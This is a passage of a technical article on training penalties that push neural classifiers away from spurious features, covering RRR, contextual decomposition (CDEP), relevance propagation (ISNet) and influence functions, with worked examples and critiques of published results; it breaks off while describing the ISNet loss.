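# Training penalties on contextual decomposition, relevance propagation and influence functions

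## What an explanation penalty is and what it needs

An explanation penalty is an extra term in a neural network's loss function, which training minimizes. The ordinary loss measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct labels. The penalty uses an explanation method to score the basis for those predictions and measures how far it is from what the developers accept. Researchers use these penalties on classifiers that reach high accuracy by relying on patterns likely to fail when conditions change.

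*Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model meant to prioritize care for pneumonia patients. It learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk of readmission. This was true in the records, because hospitals had given asthmatic patients better care from the start. But pneumonia patients with asthma are at greater risk, so a hospital that followed the model would have endangered them. *Right for Better Reasons* (Shao, Skryagin and colleagues, 2021) describes a network trained to tell horses from dogs in photographs. The network often relied on a shortcut, the source tag, which is a credit in the corner of the picture. It still scored 87% on the test set, where the photographs carried the same tags, so accuracy alone did not reveal the problem.

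Asthma and the source tag are both spurious features, which are input features that predict the label in the training data but not when the model is used. An attribution is a score for how much an input feature or group of features contributed to a model's output. A mask is an array that marks which input features the penalty applies to.

More training on the same data does not help, because the prediction loss does not distinguish between two rules that fit equally well. Ross and colleagues illustrated this with a toy data set of 5-by-5-pixel images, in which either of two independent rules is enough to determine the class. One rule is whether the four corners share a color, and the other is whether the three top-middle pixels all have different colors. Their network learned the corner rule at every restart, and learned the other rule only when they added a penalty on the corners.

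### The general loss

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretations are Useful*, write the training problem in a form that covers any penalty of this type:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X), y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\big(\text{expl}_\theta(X), \text{expl}_X\big)$$

Here θ is the network's weights, f_θ(X) is its predictions on the inputs X, and y is the correct labels. The second term measures the distance between the attributions that an explanation method computes for the current network, expl_θ(X), and the target the developer supplies, expl_X. The penalty weight λ sets how much this term counts relative to the first. For skin-lesion photographs in which colored patches appear only beside benign lesions, the attribution is the importance of the patch and the target is zero.

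The formula has three requirements. The attribution has to be differentiable with respect to the weights so that gradient descent can act on it. Someone has to supply the target. The attribution also has to describe the network faithfully, which Rieger and colleagues state as an assumption. Otherwise, training may lower the score on the patch while the network continues to use the patch. Shao and colleagues add that an unfaithful attribution may prevent training from converging.

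### RRR, the 2017 baseline

The penalty that Ross and colleagues proposed, known as RRR after their title, uses the simplest attribution available. The input gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to each input value, that is, how strongly the output responds to a slight change in one pixel. Ross and colleagues take it on the logarithms of the predicted probabilities ŷ, added up over the classes. For feature d of example n, with k running over the classes, call it g:

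$$g_{nd} = \sum_{k} \frac{\partial \log \hat{y}_{nk}}{\partial x_{nd}}$$

The loss is then:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \big(A_{nd}\, g_{nd}\big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy between labels and predicted probabilities ŷ, and the last is a standard penalty on large weights. The middle term is new, and it sums the squared input gradients at the positions where the mask A is 1. A is 1 where feature d should be irrelevant to example n and 0 elsewhere. The term disappears if A is all zeros, and if A is all ones it discourages sensitivity to every input, which is a much older technique for improving generalization.

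Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients for irrelevant features rather than enlarge them for relevant ones, because even a relevant feature should often have a small gradient far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be. They also gave each example its own row of the mask, since a feature may be misleading in one image and informative in another. They preferred a soft penalty to deleting the masked features because annotators can draw masks imprecisely.

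Training on this loss takes more than ordinary backpropagation. Normally a forward pass computes the predictions, and a backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back to the weights to find how each should change. But the middle term of RRR already contains a derivative, which takes its own backward pass to compute. Updating the weights then requires differentiating that derivative, a procedure called double backpropagation. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes it as joining the forward and backward passes into a single network of twice the depth and backpropagating through the whole. Etmann counts the linear operations (matrix multiplications or convolutions) that take up most of the time. A network of L layers needs 2L − 1 of them without a penalty and 5L − 2 with one in the general case. RRR falls under the general case because the gradient it penalizes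 is not the gradient of the prediction loss, so the two calculations can share less. A 16-layer network therefore needs 78 operations with the RRR penalty and 31 without it.

Rieger and colleagues object that second derivatives require every component of the network to be twice differentiable. Read strictly, this would exclude ReLU, a popular activation function that passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, because it has a kink at zero and no curvature anywhere else. Yet Ross and colleagues trained ReLU networks with their penalty, and Etmann's analysis shows why that works. As long as no unit switches on or off, the gradient of the raw output scores is a product of the layers' weights, so it changes with the weights and gives the penalty a slope that training can follow. The penalty jumps where a unit switches, but averaging over a batch smooths out the jumps. The extra computation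 required by double backpropagation seems to me a more serious objection.

### What other attributions measure

Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients have limits. The gradients can be close to zero far from the decision boundary, even for a feature the network depends on. When single features mean nothing by themselves, as with pixels, gradients are also hard to interpret and masks for them are hard to specify. Contextual decomposition, relevance propagation and influence functions are three other kinds of attribution, designed to answer different questions.

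Contextual decomposition (CD) estimates how much a chosen group of features contributed to the output. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) introduced it for recurrent text networks in *Beyond Word Importance*. It splits the output score into a part due solely to a chosen phrase and a part influenced by anything outside the phrase.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output score among its inputs. LRP passes the score back through the network layer by layer, and *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that the relevances in each layer add up to the output score.

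Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how a trained model would change if a training example were removed or its input slightly altered. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them from robust statistics in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

Rieger and colleagues penalize contextual decomposition scores, a method they call contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) trains a classifier to minimize layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) relevance in the image background. Shao and colleagues penalize the product of an influence-function term and the input gradient, a method they call "right for better reasons" (RBR).

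### Forms of target

The simplest target is zero importance for every pixel under a mask, as in RRR. For text, a word list can replace the mask. Rieger and colleagues planted gendered words as false clues in film reviews and set their target importance to zero. CD also allows a target for a group of features, so the penalty can apply to one importance score per class for a whole patch instead of to hundreds of individual pixels. The target can also be something other than zero. On records of criminal defendants, Rieger and colleagues pushed a network to give more importance to race and its interactions, so that it would learn how the distributions of the other features differ by race.

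Their most inventive target deals with color in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave each digit class its own color in training. No mask can separate a digit's color from its shape, since both occupy the same pixels, but a single pixel carries color and no shape. So they set the target importance of single pixels to zero and left the network free to use pixels in combination. They sampled some pixels for each batch because penalizing all of them would have taken too much computation. Shao and colleagues concede that RBR cannot take in feedback such as "color is not relevant". The single-pixel target partly expresses that feedback, but only because color is visible in one pixel and shape is not.

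Shao and colleagues extend the binary mask to signed feedback by letting each entry of A be −1, 0 or 1. They write that their loss biases the network towards features marked −1, against those marked 1, and ignores the rest. The printed formula does not do this, because it squares the product of each attribution and its entry in A, so −1 and 1 draw the same penalty. For their photograph experiments, they describe masks with 1 on the unwanted region and −1 everywhere else. Under the printed formula, such a mask would penalize the entire image regardless of where the annotator had drawn the region. Their code may differ from the formula. An implementation based on the paper should use only 0 and 1, or add a separate term for the features to be encouraged.

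### Where masks come from

People can draw masks by hand. Shao and colleagues used such masks for the source tags and for the background in photographs of diseased leaves. Rieger and colleagues point out that collecting annotations for every example can be very expensive, and they wrote rules where they could. For the skin images, they used SLIC, an algorithm that divides a picture into segments without any training, and then flagged segments by color. For text, a rule that picks out gendered words was enough. A learned segmentation model could also outline the object or the background across a large data set, but its mistakes would carry over into the classifier's targets.

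Training can also begin without any annotation. Ross and colleagues trained a network without a mask, masked the places where its input gradients were largest (often anything above 67% of the maximum), trained again, and repeated. This produces a series of networks that are accurate for different reasons. An expert still has to choose among them, but judging a handful of networks may take far less work than marking thousands of images.

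A developer may not need a mask for every example. Ross and colleagues had to annotate about a thousand of the toy color images, or 5% of the data, to switch the network from one rule to the other. When every training batch included annotated examples, 50 were enough. This is a tiny problem with two clean rules, so I would not assume the same percentages apply to photographs.

Rieger and colleagues note that a wrong mask, whatever its origin, produces a wrong model, much as wrong class labels do. A mask that spills over onto the lesion penalizes the use of real evidence, and one that misses the edge of the patch leaves part of the shortcut available. A penalty also covers only the shortcuts its developers know about. Shao and colleagues note that the rider in a horse photograph might mislead the network too, so that it might classify a dog with a rider as a horse, but they set the matter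 aside to concentrate on the tags.

### Decoy MNIST

Most of these methods have been tested on Decoy MNIST, a small test that Ross and colleagues designed, though Rieger and colleagues credit it to a later paper. It takes the MNIST digits, which are grayscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and adds a gray square of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images the shade of the square is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so the shade is 255 for a zero and 30 for a nine. In the test images the shade is random. A network that relies on the square can therefore do very well in training, but the square doesn't help it on the test images, while a network that relies on the digit is unaffected. The mask is 1 on every pixel of the square.

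In this design, the experimenter knows exactly what the spurious feature is, which is seldom possible with real data. It is also an easy case because, as Rieger and colleagues observe, the squares are always in the corners and do not mix with any other feature. Success here is therefore weak evidence that a penalty would work on shortcuts that overlap the object itself.

"Decoy MNIST" also refers to several designs. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a square in all four corners and supplies masks for only 189 training images. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) puts a colored decoy beside the digit and swaps their positions at random. It gives this difference as the likely reason its results disagree with those of Rieger and colleagues. Reported accuracies are comparable only between papers that used the same version.

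## Penalizing contextual decomposition scores

Contextual decomposition (CD) splits every value in a network's forward pass into a sum of two parts. The first, β, comes from a chosen group of input features, and the second, γ, is everything else. The group's score for a class is the β part of that class's logit, the raw output that the network later converts into a probability.

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended CD from text networks to image classifiers, and Rieger and colleagues built CDEP on the extended version.

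### The rules for image networks

At the input, β holds the original values of the group's features and zeros everywhere else, and γ holds the reverse. If the group is a colored patch in a photograph, β starts as the patch surrounded by zeros, and γ starts as the photograph with zeros in place of the patch. Each layer then passes both parts on according to a rule.

Linear and convolutional layers multiply their input by weights W and add a bias b. The multiplication can act on β and γ separately, but the bias belongs to neither. Singh and colleagues divide it in proportion to the size of the two products. Let i number the layers, and write u for the product of W and the incoming β, and v for the product of W and the incoming γ. The layer then passes on:

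$$\beta_i = u + b\,\frac{|u|}{|u| + |v|} \qquad\qquad \gamma_i = v + b\,\frac{|v|}{|u| + |v|}$$

If u is 3, v is 1 and the bias is 2, then β receives 1.5 of the bias and γ receives 0.5. The totals are 4.5 and 1.5, still in a ratio of three to one.

For ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, β passes through the function alone and γ takes whatever remains of the full output:

$$\beta_i = \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1}) \qquad\qquad \gamma_i = \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1} + \gamma_{i-1}) - \text{ReLU}(\beta_{i-1})$$

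A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window. CD finds the position of that value in the ordinary forward pass and takes β and γ from there. This can overstate a feature's effect. If a window contains a patch value of 5 and a lesion value of 4, CD attributes all 5 to the patch, although the layer would have passed on 4 without the patch. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, applies to both β and γ.

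Singh and colleagues first extended the text rules, found that the extension performed poorly on deep networks for ImageNet (a large photograph collection), and then changed how CD treats biases and ReLU. Many other splits would also add up to the right output, so their final rules are partly an engineering choice.

With this choice, each layer applies its weights and its ReLU to β alone, so apart from the biases and max-pooling, computing β is the same as running the network on an input with everything outside the group set to zero. A CD score therefore measures the output that a group can produce by itself, not how much the output would change if the group were missing.

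### The rules for text networks

The original version of CD applies to long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a cell state c from each word to the next. At word t, with ⊙ for element-by-element multiplication, the network computes:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \qquad\qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here g is new content. The gates f, i and o take values between 0 and 1 that set, respectively, how much of the old state to keep, how much new content to add and how much of the result to output. The network computes the gates and the new content from the current word, the previous output h and a bias. The classifier uses the value of h after the last word.

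The multiplications mix the chosen phrase with its context. To separate them, Murdoch and colleagues first rewrite each gate as a sum with one term for each source. If tanh acts on the sum of two sources y₁ and y₂, the share of y₁ is:

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \big[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big]\Big)$$

This is the average of what y₁ adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. With three or four sources, the average is taken over all possible orders, which is also how the Shapley value in game theory divides a payoff among players. Murdoch and colleagues got better results when they always placed the bias first.

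Once the gates are sums, the products can be expanded and each resulting term assigned to β or γ. Products of two phrase terms, or of a phrase term and a bias, go to β. Products that involve a word outside the phrase, and products of two biases, go to γ. The output gate o is not split, because splitting it brought no improvement.

Murdoch and colleagues checked CD's scores for single words against the coefficients of a logistic regression, which can be read directly as word importance. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film review sentences labeled positive or negative, CD's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the coefficients. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a reference input, reached 0.72, and the other methods reached at most 0.51. On Yelp reviews, CD's correlation was 0.52, within the other methods' range of 0.34 to 0.56.

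The phrase scores are the better argument for CD. In "used to be my favorite", CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the four comparison methods did not score "favorite" as positive.

These scores are still approximate. β and γ add up to the output by construction, but words interact nonlinearly, and *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) points out that CD can misallocate credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words. This misallocation matters more for a penalty than the total does, because the penalty acts on β and ignores γ.

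### A dependence that the score misses

A single invented unit shows how much can end up in γ. Let the unit compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with no bias, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Its output is 1. The published rules give these values:

| Chosen group | β before ReLU | γ before ReLU | Score (β after ReLU) | γ after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| x₂ | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

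*Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) defines the interaction between two groups as the score of the combined group minus the scores of the original groups. Here the interaction is 1 − 2 − 0 = −1.

Suppose x₂ is the spurious feature and the developer sets its target score to zero. Its score in this unit is already zero, so the penalty is zero. The penalty's gradient is also zero, because β before the ReLU is −1, where the function is flat. But the unit still depends on x₂, since setting x₂ to 0 would raise the output from 1 to 2. The input gradient for x₂ is −1, so a penalty on input gradients, such as RRR, would penalize this dependence.

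The older averaging rule would also have registered it. Applied to ReLU instead of tanh, that rule gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5. So x₂ is hidden in this unit because of the new ReLU rule, which was part of the change that made CD work on deep image networks.

A skin-lesion classifier could plausibly contain such a unit. If x₁ is an irregular lesion border and x₂ is a colored patch, the patch suppresses evidence of cancer without producing a signal of its own. The patch would probably affect other units too, and the penalty could act on those. How often trained networks suppress evidence this way would have to be measured, since it can't be determined from one unit.

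Joint effects occur in real networks. Singh and colleagues examined an ImageNet classifier that had labeled a hockey photograph "puck". The network relied on both the puck and the player's skates, and the CD scores distinguished "puck" from the other leading classes only when the two regions were scored together. Pushing the skates' score to zero would not directly change what they contribute in combination with the puck, because CD assigns that part to γ.

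The developer can target such effects by choosing different groups. One option is to penalize the interaction itself, which requires scoring each region separately and the two combined. Another is to penalize γ after inverting the mask, so that the group is everything except the spurious feature. In the unit above, choosing x₁ as the group gives a γ of −1, which is exactly the effect of adding x₂. In a deep network, the match would be looser because of the biases and max-pooling. The published CDEP loss penalizes only β, so the second option would require changing the loss.

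### The CDEP loss

Rieger and colleagues add the CD scores to the usual cross-entropy as follows:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta \; \sum_i \sum_c -y_{i,c} \log f_\theta(x_i)_c \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \sum_S \big\lVert \beta(x_{i,S}) - \text{expl}_{x_{i,S}} \big\rVert_1$$

The index i runs over training examples, c over classes and S over the feature groups the developer wants to control. For each group, β is a list with one score per class, and expl is the list of targets. The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences.

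A training step runs the ordinary forward pass, runs CD once for each group, adds the two losses and backpropagates. Because CD computes its scores in a forward pass, the loss contains no gradient and needs no double backpropagation. Singh and colleagues describe the computation for one CD run as comparable to that for a forward pass, so the penalty suits a few large groups better than hundreds of single pixels.

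Rieger and colleagues write that they apply a softmax to the CD output to make it easier to compare with the targets. A softmax converts a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. But the printed loss contains no softmax, and the CD output has both a β and a γ for every class, so it is unclear which numbers the softmax should combine.

One reading is that the softmax runs across the classes. The β scores would then sum to 1 whatever the network did, so their L1 distance from a target of all zeros would always be 1. A constant penalty cannot train the network, so this reading does not work with the zero targets that Rieger and colleagues describe.

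The alternative is that the softmax runs across β and γ within each class. The score then becomes the group's share:

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + e^{\gamma}}$$

This share can approach zero, so the penalty can work, but a low share doesn't mean that β is zero. When β is zero, the share is 0.12 if γ is 2 and 0.02 if γ is 4. Training could reduce the penalty by making β negative or by making γ larger. For example, it could raise the last layer's bias by the same amount for every class, which would leave the predictions unchanged but add mostly to γ if γ is the larger part.

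The algebra supports the second reading, though the paper does not confirm it. In the instructions for their released code, *deep explanation penalization*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues tell users to add the CD scores to the loss and refer them to example notebooks. Anyone trying to reproduce the published numbers should check the softmax in those notebooks. For a new project, the printed formula without a softmax is simpler to interpret, because its penalty is zero only when every β matches its target.

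### Planted words in film reviews

For their text experiments, Rieger and colleagues planted the false clues in the SST training sentences and trained a two-layer LSTM to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The test sentences did not carry the planted pattern. They made three versions of the data:

- In the first, they inserted "text" at a random place in every positive sentence and "video" in every negative one. Neither word occurred anywhere else in the data.
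- In the second, they changed the articles so that "a" appeared only in positive sentences and "the" only in negative ones. This affected 27% of the sentences.
- In the third, they did the same with "she" for positive and "he" for negative, which affected about 2% of the sentences and produced lines such as "pacino is the best she's been in years".

In each version they penalized the CD scores of the planted words.

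| Planted clue | Test accuracy without penalty | Test accuracy with CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| "text" and "video" | 56.6 ± 5.8% | 75.4 ± 0.9% |
| "a" and "the" | 57.8 ± 0.8% | 68.2 ± 0.8% |
| "she" and "he" | 64.2 ± 3.1% | 78.0 ± 3.0% |

The gains of 10 to 19 percentage points are large compared with the spread, although Rieger and colleagues do not say how many runs they averaged. They measured the pronoun results only on test sentences that contain one of the pronouns, and accuracy on the other sentences did not change.

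CDEP seems to have recovered only part of the accuracy lost to the planted clues. Singh and colleagues' LSTM reached 86.2% on SST without such clues. Compared with that figure, CDEP recovered a little under two thirds of the lost accuracy for the inserted words and about a third for the articles, though the comparison is rough because their LSTM was a different network.

The article result is also odd because the reported accuracy, 57.8%, is so low. Rieger and colleagues mention restricting the test set only for the pronouns, which suggests that they tested the articles on all sentences. In the article version, 73% of the training sentences carried no false clue, so the network should have learned ordinary sentiment words from them. If it classified 85% of the article-free test sentences correctly and guessed on the rest, its accuracy would be about 75%. Either the false clue disrupted the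 network much more than its frequency suggests, or the test set differed from the description.

Rieger and colleagues also report no text results for RRR or for deleting the spurious words from the input. A developer who can list those words can delete them, and deleting "text" and "video" would restore the original sentences exactly. The experiments are good evidence that a CD penalty can change which words an LSTM relies on, but they don't show that the penalty is preferable to deletion when deletion is possible.

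### Raising the importance of race

Deletion is less useful when other features carry the same information. Rieger and colleagues examined this problem with the COMPAS data set, which contains records of criminal defendants, including whether they reoffended within two years. They trained networks with two hidden layers of five units each to predict reoffending from features such as age, sex, previous felonies and type of crime. They limited the analysis to black and white defendants.

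They measured fairness by the wrongful conviction rate, the share of defendants who did not reoffend but whom the network would have recommended for incarceration. An ordinary network had a rate of 0.47 for black defendants and 0.22 for white defendants. Hiding race from the network barely helped, which Rieger and colleagues attribute to other differences between the groups, such as age. They then used CDEP to raise the importance of race and its interactions, whereas the text experiments had used it to lower the importance of features.

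| Network | Test accuracy | Wrongful conviction rate, black defendants | Wrongful conviction rate, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.8 ± 1.0% | 0.47 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| Race hidden | 68.5 ± 0.3% | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.01 |
| CDEP | 68.8 ± 0.3% | 0.39 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.01 |

Each figure is an average over five runs. If the ± values are standard deviations, the standard error of each average is a little less than half as large. The fall from 0.47 to 0.39 for black defendants is then more than three standard errors and is probably not due to random variation between training runs.

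The evidence that CDEP narrows the gap between the groups is weaker. The gap falls from 0.25 in the ordinary network to 0.19 with CDEP, a change of roughly two standard errors if the two rates vary independently. The gap with CDEP is only 0.02 smaller than the gap with race hidden, a difference of about one standard error, so five runs cannot establish that CDEP narrows it more.

Repeated training on the same split also neither measures nor reduces the uncertainty that comes from which defendants are in the test set. After exclusions the test set held about 530 people, and only those who did not reoffend count towards the wrongful conviction rate. If 150 of them were black, a rate near 0.4 would have a standard error of 0.04 from this source alone.

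CDEP reduced false alarms in both groups, but accuracy rose by only one percentage point over the ordinary network, so the CDEP network probably missed more of the defendants who did reoffend. Rieger and colleagues do not report its miss rate, and without it a reader cannot tell whether the network got better at distinguishing defendants who would reoffend from those who would not, or simply recommended incarceration less often.

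It is also uncertain how the penalty acted on the interactions. CD assigns the joint effects of race with age or previous felonies to γ, so the score for race alone excludes them. A penalty that raises these effects has to score groups that contain both race and other features. The fairness results do not show whether the interactions changed as intended, because a shift in the network's overall tendency to recommend incarceration could produce similar figures.

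### Networks without ready-made rules

CD works only on networks in which every type of layer has a splitting rule. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) raise this objection in a later revision of *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, where they respond to CDEP. They note that someone has to write the rules by hand and argue that CD may be difficult or impossible to use with attention, the mechanism that lets each position in a sequence draw information from the others.

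Erion and colleagues propose a competing penalty based on expected gradients, a method that multiplies input gradients by the difference between an input and a reference example and averages the result over many references. It works on any network for which standard software can compute gradients. Erion and colleagues have an interest in the comparison with CDEP, but Rieger and colleagues, who developed CDEP, concede that their code does not always work for all types of networks. They warn users that an error may require them to write a custom function that goes through the layers.

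The first extension of CD to image networks produced valid splits but performed poorly on deep networks. A developer who writes a rule for a new layer therefore has to test whether its scores are informative before training against them. Existing code saves some of this work for the architectures it covers. The original code is in PyTorch, and *Re-CDEP* reimplements the method in TensorFlow for the three text tasks, the skin-lesion task and Decoy MNIST.

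*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extends CD to transformers, the attention-based networks behind modern language models. At each position, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares one position's query with the keys of the others, converts the results into attention weights with a softmax, and uses the weights to average the values.

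The queries, keys and values come from linear layers, so the rule with the shared bias applies to them. When a query is compared with a key, β is the product of their β parts divided by a constant, and γ is the rest of the full result. The softmax of this β gives the β attention weights. Multiplying these weights by the β part of the values gives the β output, and γ is again the remainder. Hsu and colleagues present the method as compatible with all common transformer types, including those like BERT, which read a whole text at once, and those like GPT, which generate text word by word.

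Under the attention rule, the size of a penalty on a spurious word's CD score would not follow how strongly the network attends to that word in the first layer. Suppose the group is one spurious word in a ten-word sentence, and another word directs 90% of its attention to it. The other word's query contains nothing from the group, so its β part is zero, and so is every β comparison it makes. A softmax of ten zeros gives each word a weight of 0.1. The spurious word contributes nine tenths of its value, but CD credits it with only one tenth and puts the other eight tenths into γ. The score would be the same if the network had ignored the word. A zero target could still push the word's value towards zero. Later layers are more complicated, because information from the group has by then spread to other positions.

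Hsu and colleagues used their rules to search trained models for circuits, the small sets of attention heads responsible for a particular task. On three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand, their method recovered the circuits with an average ROC AUC of 97%, where a perfect ranking of the heads scores 100% and a random one 50%. It took seconds, while an earlier automatic method often took hours.

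This is good evidence that CD scores can identify important parts of a transformer. Hsu and colleagues did not use the scores as a training penalty. The formulas allow it, since matrix products and softmaxes are differentiable. But training with a penalty changes the network being scored, so even if the scores describe a fixed transformer well, lowering a word's score might not stop the transformer from using the word. Testing this would require a training experiment like the one with planted words, with an unbiased test set and deletion of the words as a baseline.

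## Penalizing relevance-propagation heatmaps

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the logit for one class back through the network until every pixel has a share of it, called the pixel's relevance. These values form a heatmap the size of the image. Relevance is positive if the pixel raised the logit and negative if the pixel lowered it.

*Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024) uses these heatmaps in a training penalty for images with spurious features in the background. The resulting classifier is ISNet, short for implicit segmentation neural network. A mask outlines the object in each training image, and the penalty pushes the relevance outside the outline towards zero.

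### The propagation rules

Take a layer with inputs a_j and weights w_jk. Before its activation function, output k is:

$$z_k = \sum_j w_{jk}\, a_j$$

The sum includes the bias, written as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. If output k holds relevance R_k, the basic rule, LRP-0, gives input j:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}\, a_j}{z_k}\, R_k$$

Each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution. The bias also receives a share, which does not reach the pixels, so the pixels' relevances sum exactly to the logit only in a network without biases.

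LRP-0 is unstable when z_k is close to zero. LRP-ε adds a small positive constant ε to the size of the denominator:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}\, a_j}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_k)}\, R_k$$

A third rule, LRP-z⁺, counts only positive contributions. With x⁺ for the larger of x and 0, it is:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(w_{jk}\, a_j)^+}{\sum_i (w_{ik}\, a_i)^+}\, R_k$$

The unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, whose dependence on x₂ the contextual decomposition (CD) score missed, shows how the rules differ. Its output is 1, and if its relevance is also 1, the inputs receive:

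| Rule | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2 | −1 |
| LRP-ε with ε = 0.1 | 1.82 | −0.91 |
| LRP-z⁺ | 1 | 0 |

If x₂ is the spurious feature, a penalty on the absolute value of its relevance can have an effect under LRP-0 and LRP-ε. It can't under LRP-z⁺ because x₂ only suppresses the unit, which is also why the penalty on CD scores couldn't have an effect.

LRP-0 and LRP-ε still miss some dependence. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 the unit outputs 0, so it has no relevance to distribute, although setting x₂ to 0 would raise the output to 1. The input gradient is also zero there. The variant of the CD penalty that inverts the mask and penalizes γ would detect this case, because γ would be −1.

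Both rules also multiply by the input value, so a black pixel stored as 0 gets no relevance, however much the network's output depends on its being black. Bassi and colleagues use a different rule, LRP-zᴮ, in the first layer. It accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can have, so a black pixel can receive relevance. In their preliminary tests, ISNet also worked with LRP-ε in the first layer, but it was more accurate with LRP-zᴮ.

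### LRP-ε as a modified gradient

*Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* shows that LRP-ε needs very little special code when all the hidden activations are ReLUs. The derivation tracks G, the relevance of a value divided by the value itself. Substituting R = G × a into the LRP-ε rule gives:

$$G_j = \sum_k w_{jk}\, A(z_k)\, G_k \qquad\qquad A(z) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{z}{z+\varepsilon} & z \ge 0 \\[4pt] 0 & z < 0 \end{cases}$$

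Backpropagation computes the ordinary gradient with the same formula, except that A(z) is 1 for every active unit. Both start from the same last-layer weights. An LRP-ε heatmap is therefore a gradient with a modified factor at each ReLU, multiplied by the input. With ε = 0, it is exactly the gradient times the input.

The resulting implementation, LRP-Flex, has four steps:

1. Change the backward pass of every ReLU so that it multiplies the incoming value by a/(a + ε), where a is the output of that ReLU.
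2. Run the image through the network and store the ReLU outputs.
3. Ask the software library for the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to the image. Because of the first step, the library returns G instead.
4. Multiply G by the image, pixel by pixel.

The change to the ReLUs has to be turned off when the library computes the gradient of the loss for the weight update. Each ReLU module may appear only once in the network, and no later operation may overwrite its stored output. Like RRR, the penalty needs double backpropagation because its gradient is taken through a backward pass. LRP-Flex handles LRP-ε but not LRP-z⁺. LRP-z⁺ requires the older LRP Block, which has about 4,000 lines of code and separate parts for each architecture.

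The constant ε mainly weakens the influence of barely active units. At the usual setting of 0.01, a unit with an output of 1 passes back 99% of what it receives, and a unit with an output of 0.01 passes back half. Bassi and colleagues argue that this makes heatmaps less noisy and more faithful. They reason that LRP approximates a Taylor expansion at each unit, and that ε moves the expansion's reference point much closer to the actual data. But by their own formula, the reference point for a unit with an output of 1 moves only 1% closer, so the argument is convincing only for units whose outputs are about as small as ε.

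Their experiments support using ε more strongly than the theory does. They trained a version of ISNet that penalizes the gradient times the input and compared it with the LRP-ε version on images with planted geometric shapes. They measured macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results. With the 121-layer DenseNet121 on chest X-rays, the LRP-ε version scored 0.775 after they removed the shapes, and the gradient version scored 0.544. With the 19-layer VGG-19 on dog photographs, the two scored about the same, 0.553 and 0.545. The larger gap in the deeper network would fit an effect that builds up over many layers, but the data sets also differed.

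Smoother training may also contribute. The factor in an ordinary gradient jumps from 0 to 1 when a unit switches on, whereas a/(a + ε) rises continuously from 0. The rise is steep at ε = 0.01, but the penalty doesn't have the jumps that RRR has.

### The ISNet loss

ISNet combines the classification loss L_C and the heatmap loss L_LRP with a number P between 0 and 1:

$$L = (1-P)\,L_C + P\,L_{\text{LRP}} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{LRP}} = w_1 L_1 + w_2 L_2$$

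Apart from the overall scale, this is the general explanation penalty with λ = P/(1 − P). The faster versions of ISNet used a P of 0.7 on X-rays, equivalent to a λ of about 2.3, and mostly 0.9 on digits and dogs, equivalent to a λ of 9.

L₁ penalizes relevance in the background. The mask is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the opposite of the mask in RRR. For each heatmap, the calculation is as follows:

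1. Take absolute values, so that evidence for and against the class counts equally.
2. Divide the heatmap by the average absolute relevance of the object's pixels.
3. Set the object's pixels to zero, leaving only the background.
4. Sort the values from largest to smallest and take a weighted average r, with weights 1, d, d² and so on.
5. Compute r/(r + E), where E is normally 1, and take the cross-entropy between the result and zero.

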